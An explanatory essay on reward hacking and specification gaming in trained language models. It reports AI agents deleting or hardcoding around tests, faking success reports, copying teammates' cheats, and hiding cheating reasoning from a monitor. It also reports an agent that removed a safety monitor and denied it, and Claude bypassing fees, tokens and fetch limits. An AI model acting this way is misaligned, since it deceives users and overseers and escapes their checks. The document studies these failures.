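Engineers therefore train the model further, usually on examples of good responses and then by reinforcement learning. Companies train models to produce work that human evaluators prefer, as Vaid notes in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). A reward model fitted to people's choices can score the responses. When a program can check the results, engineers can use verifiable rewards instead. For example, a mathematics answer might earn a reward of 1 if it matches the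 known solution, and code might earn 1 if it passes its tests.

The policy gradient works here much as it did for football. The situation is the text so far, including the instruction, and the action is the next word or part of a word. The reward comes when the response is complete.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for the same instruction, and two of them pass all the tests. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Engineers may subtract this average to reduce noise, which gives each program that passed 0.75 and each one that failed −0.25. Training then makes the words of the two successful programs more likely and those of the other six less likely. An honest attempt that fails because of one typo gets −0.25. If one of the two successful programs passed because the model deleted the difficult tests, it still gets 0.75, and the model becomes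 more likely to delete tests.

The instruction may well have included "do not change the tests". But if the reward code checks only whether the tests passed, the model gets no extra reward for obeying that sentence. An engineer can add code that detects changes to the tests, but will then need more code for the next way of cheating.

Someone who types an instruction into a finished model doesn't have to write coded rules. The model can also apply what it has learned to tasks its engineers never thought of, which is an advance over training a new network for each game. But its behavior comes partly from many rewards that other people wrote and that the user can't inspect.

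*Specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies the coded objective in an unintended way, also seems to increase with this kind of training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it in models from all the leading companies. Reinforcement learning for reasoning increased it substantially, and so did letting a model reason for longer before answering. The researchers had no access to the companies' training environments, so they couldn't tell whether the models were reusing tricks that had earned rewards in training or had learned a general style of reasoning that finds tricks.

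The effects may spread beyond programming. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic studied a model trained in real coding environments used to develop Claude. The model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

Punishing the cheating doesn't always remove it. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. The reasoning was good evidence of cheating until the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the model then kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid the intention.

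### Passing tests and writing correct software

Software tests are a natural source of verifiable rewards, because programmers write them anyway and a computer can run them in seconds. A test gives a program an input and compares the output with the expected answer.

Suppose an engineer wants a function that reports the result of a football match, and writes three tests: 2–1 is a win, 0–3 is a loss and 1–1 is a draw. This function passes all three:

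```
def result(our_goals, their_goals):
    if (our_goals, their_goals) == (2, 1):
        return "win"
    if (our_goals, their_goals) == (0, 3):
        return "loss"
    return "draw"
```

It also reports a 5–0 victory as a draw. If each side can score from 0 to 9 goals, there are 100 possible scores, and the function is right for only 12 of them: the ten draws and the two scores it has memorised.

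Tests are still useful for checking people's work. A programmer who is trying to solve the problem rarely writes code like this, so code that passes a sensible set of tests is usually close to correct. This depends on how people normally program, just as the score in CoastRunners was a fair measure of progress only while players were trying to finish the race.

In real use, coding agents (language models that edit and run software over many steps) sometimes sacrifice tests to finish the job. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests to a new format deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported the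 conversion as complete with a green tick. A rate of 2% is low enough for users to come to trust the agents' summaries, but 2% of 8,600 sessions is about 170.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

When a model's program passes its tests, it is usually hard to tell whether the model cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one of the tests requires it to report that 7 is not prime. A model that follows the description will fail, so the share of tasks passed is the rate of cheating.

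ImpossibleBench has two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer in the tests. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that expects a different answer for the same input, so no ordinary function can pass both. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software with many files. The models could read and edit the tests but were told not to change them. They could submit up to ten attempts and were shown which tests had failed.

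GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3.

The one-off results are open to an innocent explanation. In real projects, tests often settle details that a description leaves vague, so a model might take the altered test as a correction. That explanation doesn't work for the conflicting tests, which a model can pass only with a trick. Zhong and colleagues found four:

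- editing the tests, which the instructions forbade
- recognising the test and returning whatever answer it expects
- counting how often the test has called the function, and giving a different answer the second time
- returning a special object that counts as equal to anything

The last three tricks leave the test files unchanged, so they literally obey the instruction "do not modify the tests". OpenAI's models used all four tricks, while the Claude models and the open model Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

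### How much does stricter wording help?

One could object that a model can't be blamed for breaking a rule nobody gave it. The study's loosest instructions asked for a function that followed the description and passed all the tests. When the description and the tests conflict, no program can do both, and a model that favours the tests has still obeyed half the request. An experiment with only those instructions would mostly show that people should write clearer ones.

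Zhong and colleagues' strictest wording closes that gap. It tells the model to evaluate the tests critically, to stop and explain if any test contradicts the description, and not to shape the code merely to pass. They used this wording for the headline results above where possible, and compared it with looser versions:

| Conflicting tasks | Model | Looser wording | Strictest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
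| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

Most of GPT-5's cheating on the short problems came from the wording, but on the larger repairs it still cheated in more than half the tasks after being told to stop. An engineer who had tuned the wording on short problems and then used it for real repairs would have been unpleasantly surprised by how often the model cheated.

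Letting models end the task by flagging it for a human worked better for some of them. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The rules of the original experiment may have contributed to the cheating, because a model that reported a bad test still received another failure message and another turn. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised honest success on the unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

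Engineers can also restrict access to the tests. Hiding them reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. Making them read-only preserved ordinary performance and stopped edits to them, but not other kinds of cheating. Language models that reviewed the transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on the larger ones.

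### When a teammate's cheat passes

The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025. In November 2026, Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents using newer models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test and a rule against cheating on it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

When agents running the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When the instructions also stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents (44%) cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents in teams (6%) cheated, although they had the same empty record of earlier work. The added sentence only described how the check worked; it didn't permit cheating, and the instructions still prohibited it.

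Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' submissions, with a label on each one showing whether the system had accepted it. The table gives the share of agents who cheated:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat serves as permission, much as people break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. In support of this, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Permission can't be the whole explanation, though, because copying was still common. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, and the teammate's code also showed the agents a method that worked. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172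 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw the rejected code still went on to cheat.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came in time. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater's work. That number fell to 12 when a teammate had posted a warning, and to 2 when there were two warnings. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

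The cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission was labelled "accepted", cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

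Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. By the 3/n rule, this is good evidence that its cheating rate in this situation is below about 4%. It is weaker evidence about Claude models in general, because Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the figures don't show how often cheating would start in an ordinary team.

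The agents received no reward during these experiments, and their parameters stayed fixed. Only the text they read changed, so an engineer can test a model thoroughly by itself and still not know how it will behave when it can read other models' work.

### Working around restrictions

Models have pushed past limits on real websites, not just in artificial programming tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, found ways to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the actions had minimal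 real-world impact.

A person sent to fetch a document would usually take a request for payment as a reason to pay or to come back and ask. Russell's coffee-fetching robot kills the other customers because its objective doesn't mention them. Claude's case is different because it was trained on so much human writing that it has ample information about what fees and access tokens are for. If asked whether it is acceptable to bypass one, it would very probably give a sensible answer, but that knowledge doesn't always determine what it does in the middle of a task.

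More serious incidents arose from cybersecurity exercises. In a September assessment, Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned but narrow, noting that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given" and sometimes tried to stop. When Anthropic then edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

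OpenAI has had similar trouble. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the company disclosed in October that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Companies chose to publish these examples, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how often a model met a restriction and stopped. The examples do show that the failures happen outside tests that researchers designed to provoke them.

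### Rules of conduct in prose

No user can list every restriction in every request, so companies also write general rules for their models. OpenAI's rules are in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". It is formal in the way a company policy is. People wrote it in English, and no verifier can prove that a model meets it.

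*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, explains why the company relies on its models' judgement. As models take more consequential actions, they will meet situations that their instructions "don't explicitly address", and they need some grasp of human intentions and values to act well there. Van Roy described the same problem for reward functions, which may have to score infinitely many situations. OpenAI responds by describing what should matter and leaving the model to apply it.

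The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under it, OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

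A model that uses judgement may follow its own idea of what people want. According to the OpenAI passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases people failed to anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. In OpenAI's example, a user is about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

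Other passages apply directly to the incidents above. The model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action or doing it indirectly. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, considers the Spec a solid document but objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. That is a serious weakness in a text meant to guide judgement. A model should respect both what users ask for and what they care about, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give each when they conflict. The prose leaves that open, whereas someone writing a reward function would have had to choose a number.

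Anthropic's equivalent for Claude is called a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October changes widened the difference. OpenAI removed passages about kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, partly because it considered them "style guidance", and Mowshowitz regrets this because he thinks they were about more than style. In principle, a rule of action is easier to check, since an observer can see whether a model sent the email. Good character might carry over better to situations that no rule covers, but an observer would have to infer it from many actions. The incidents don't show which approach works better, because models from both companies have broken restrictions.

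### Testing whether a model follows the prose

OpenAI has to train its models to follow the Spec, and Constantin quotes the company's admission that they "do not yet fully reflect" it. If the training uses reinforcement learning, a person or another model must turn "faithful to human intent" into a score for each response, and that score is still a proxy for that goal.

Testing needs the same kind of judgement. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that, for an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI used AI-generated prompts reviewed by experts, scenarios covering routine and complex cases, and a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. These methods sample a model's behaviour, so a good result shows only that the model did well on the situations somebody thought to include, as judged by whoever marked the answers. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*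 (2026) says of the company's own tests that "safer than its predecessor" means a model scored better on evaluations that somebody built.

A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it appears to be under examination. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

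This is reassuring about those six models, but it makes test scores harder to interpret, because a score partly reflects the model's guess about what the test was for. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity to look for evidence of such awareness. The forum user cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that reviewers connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.
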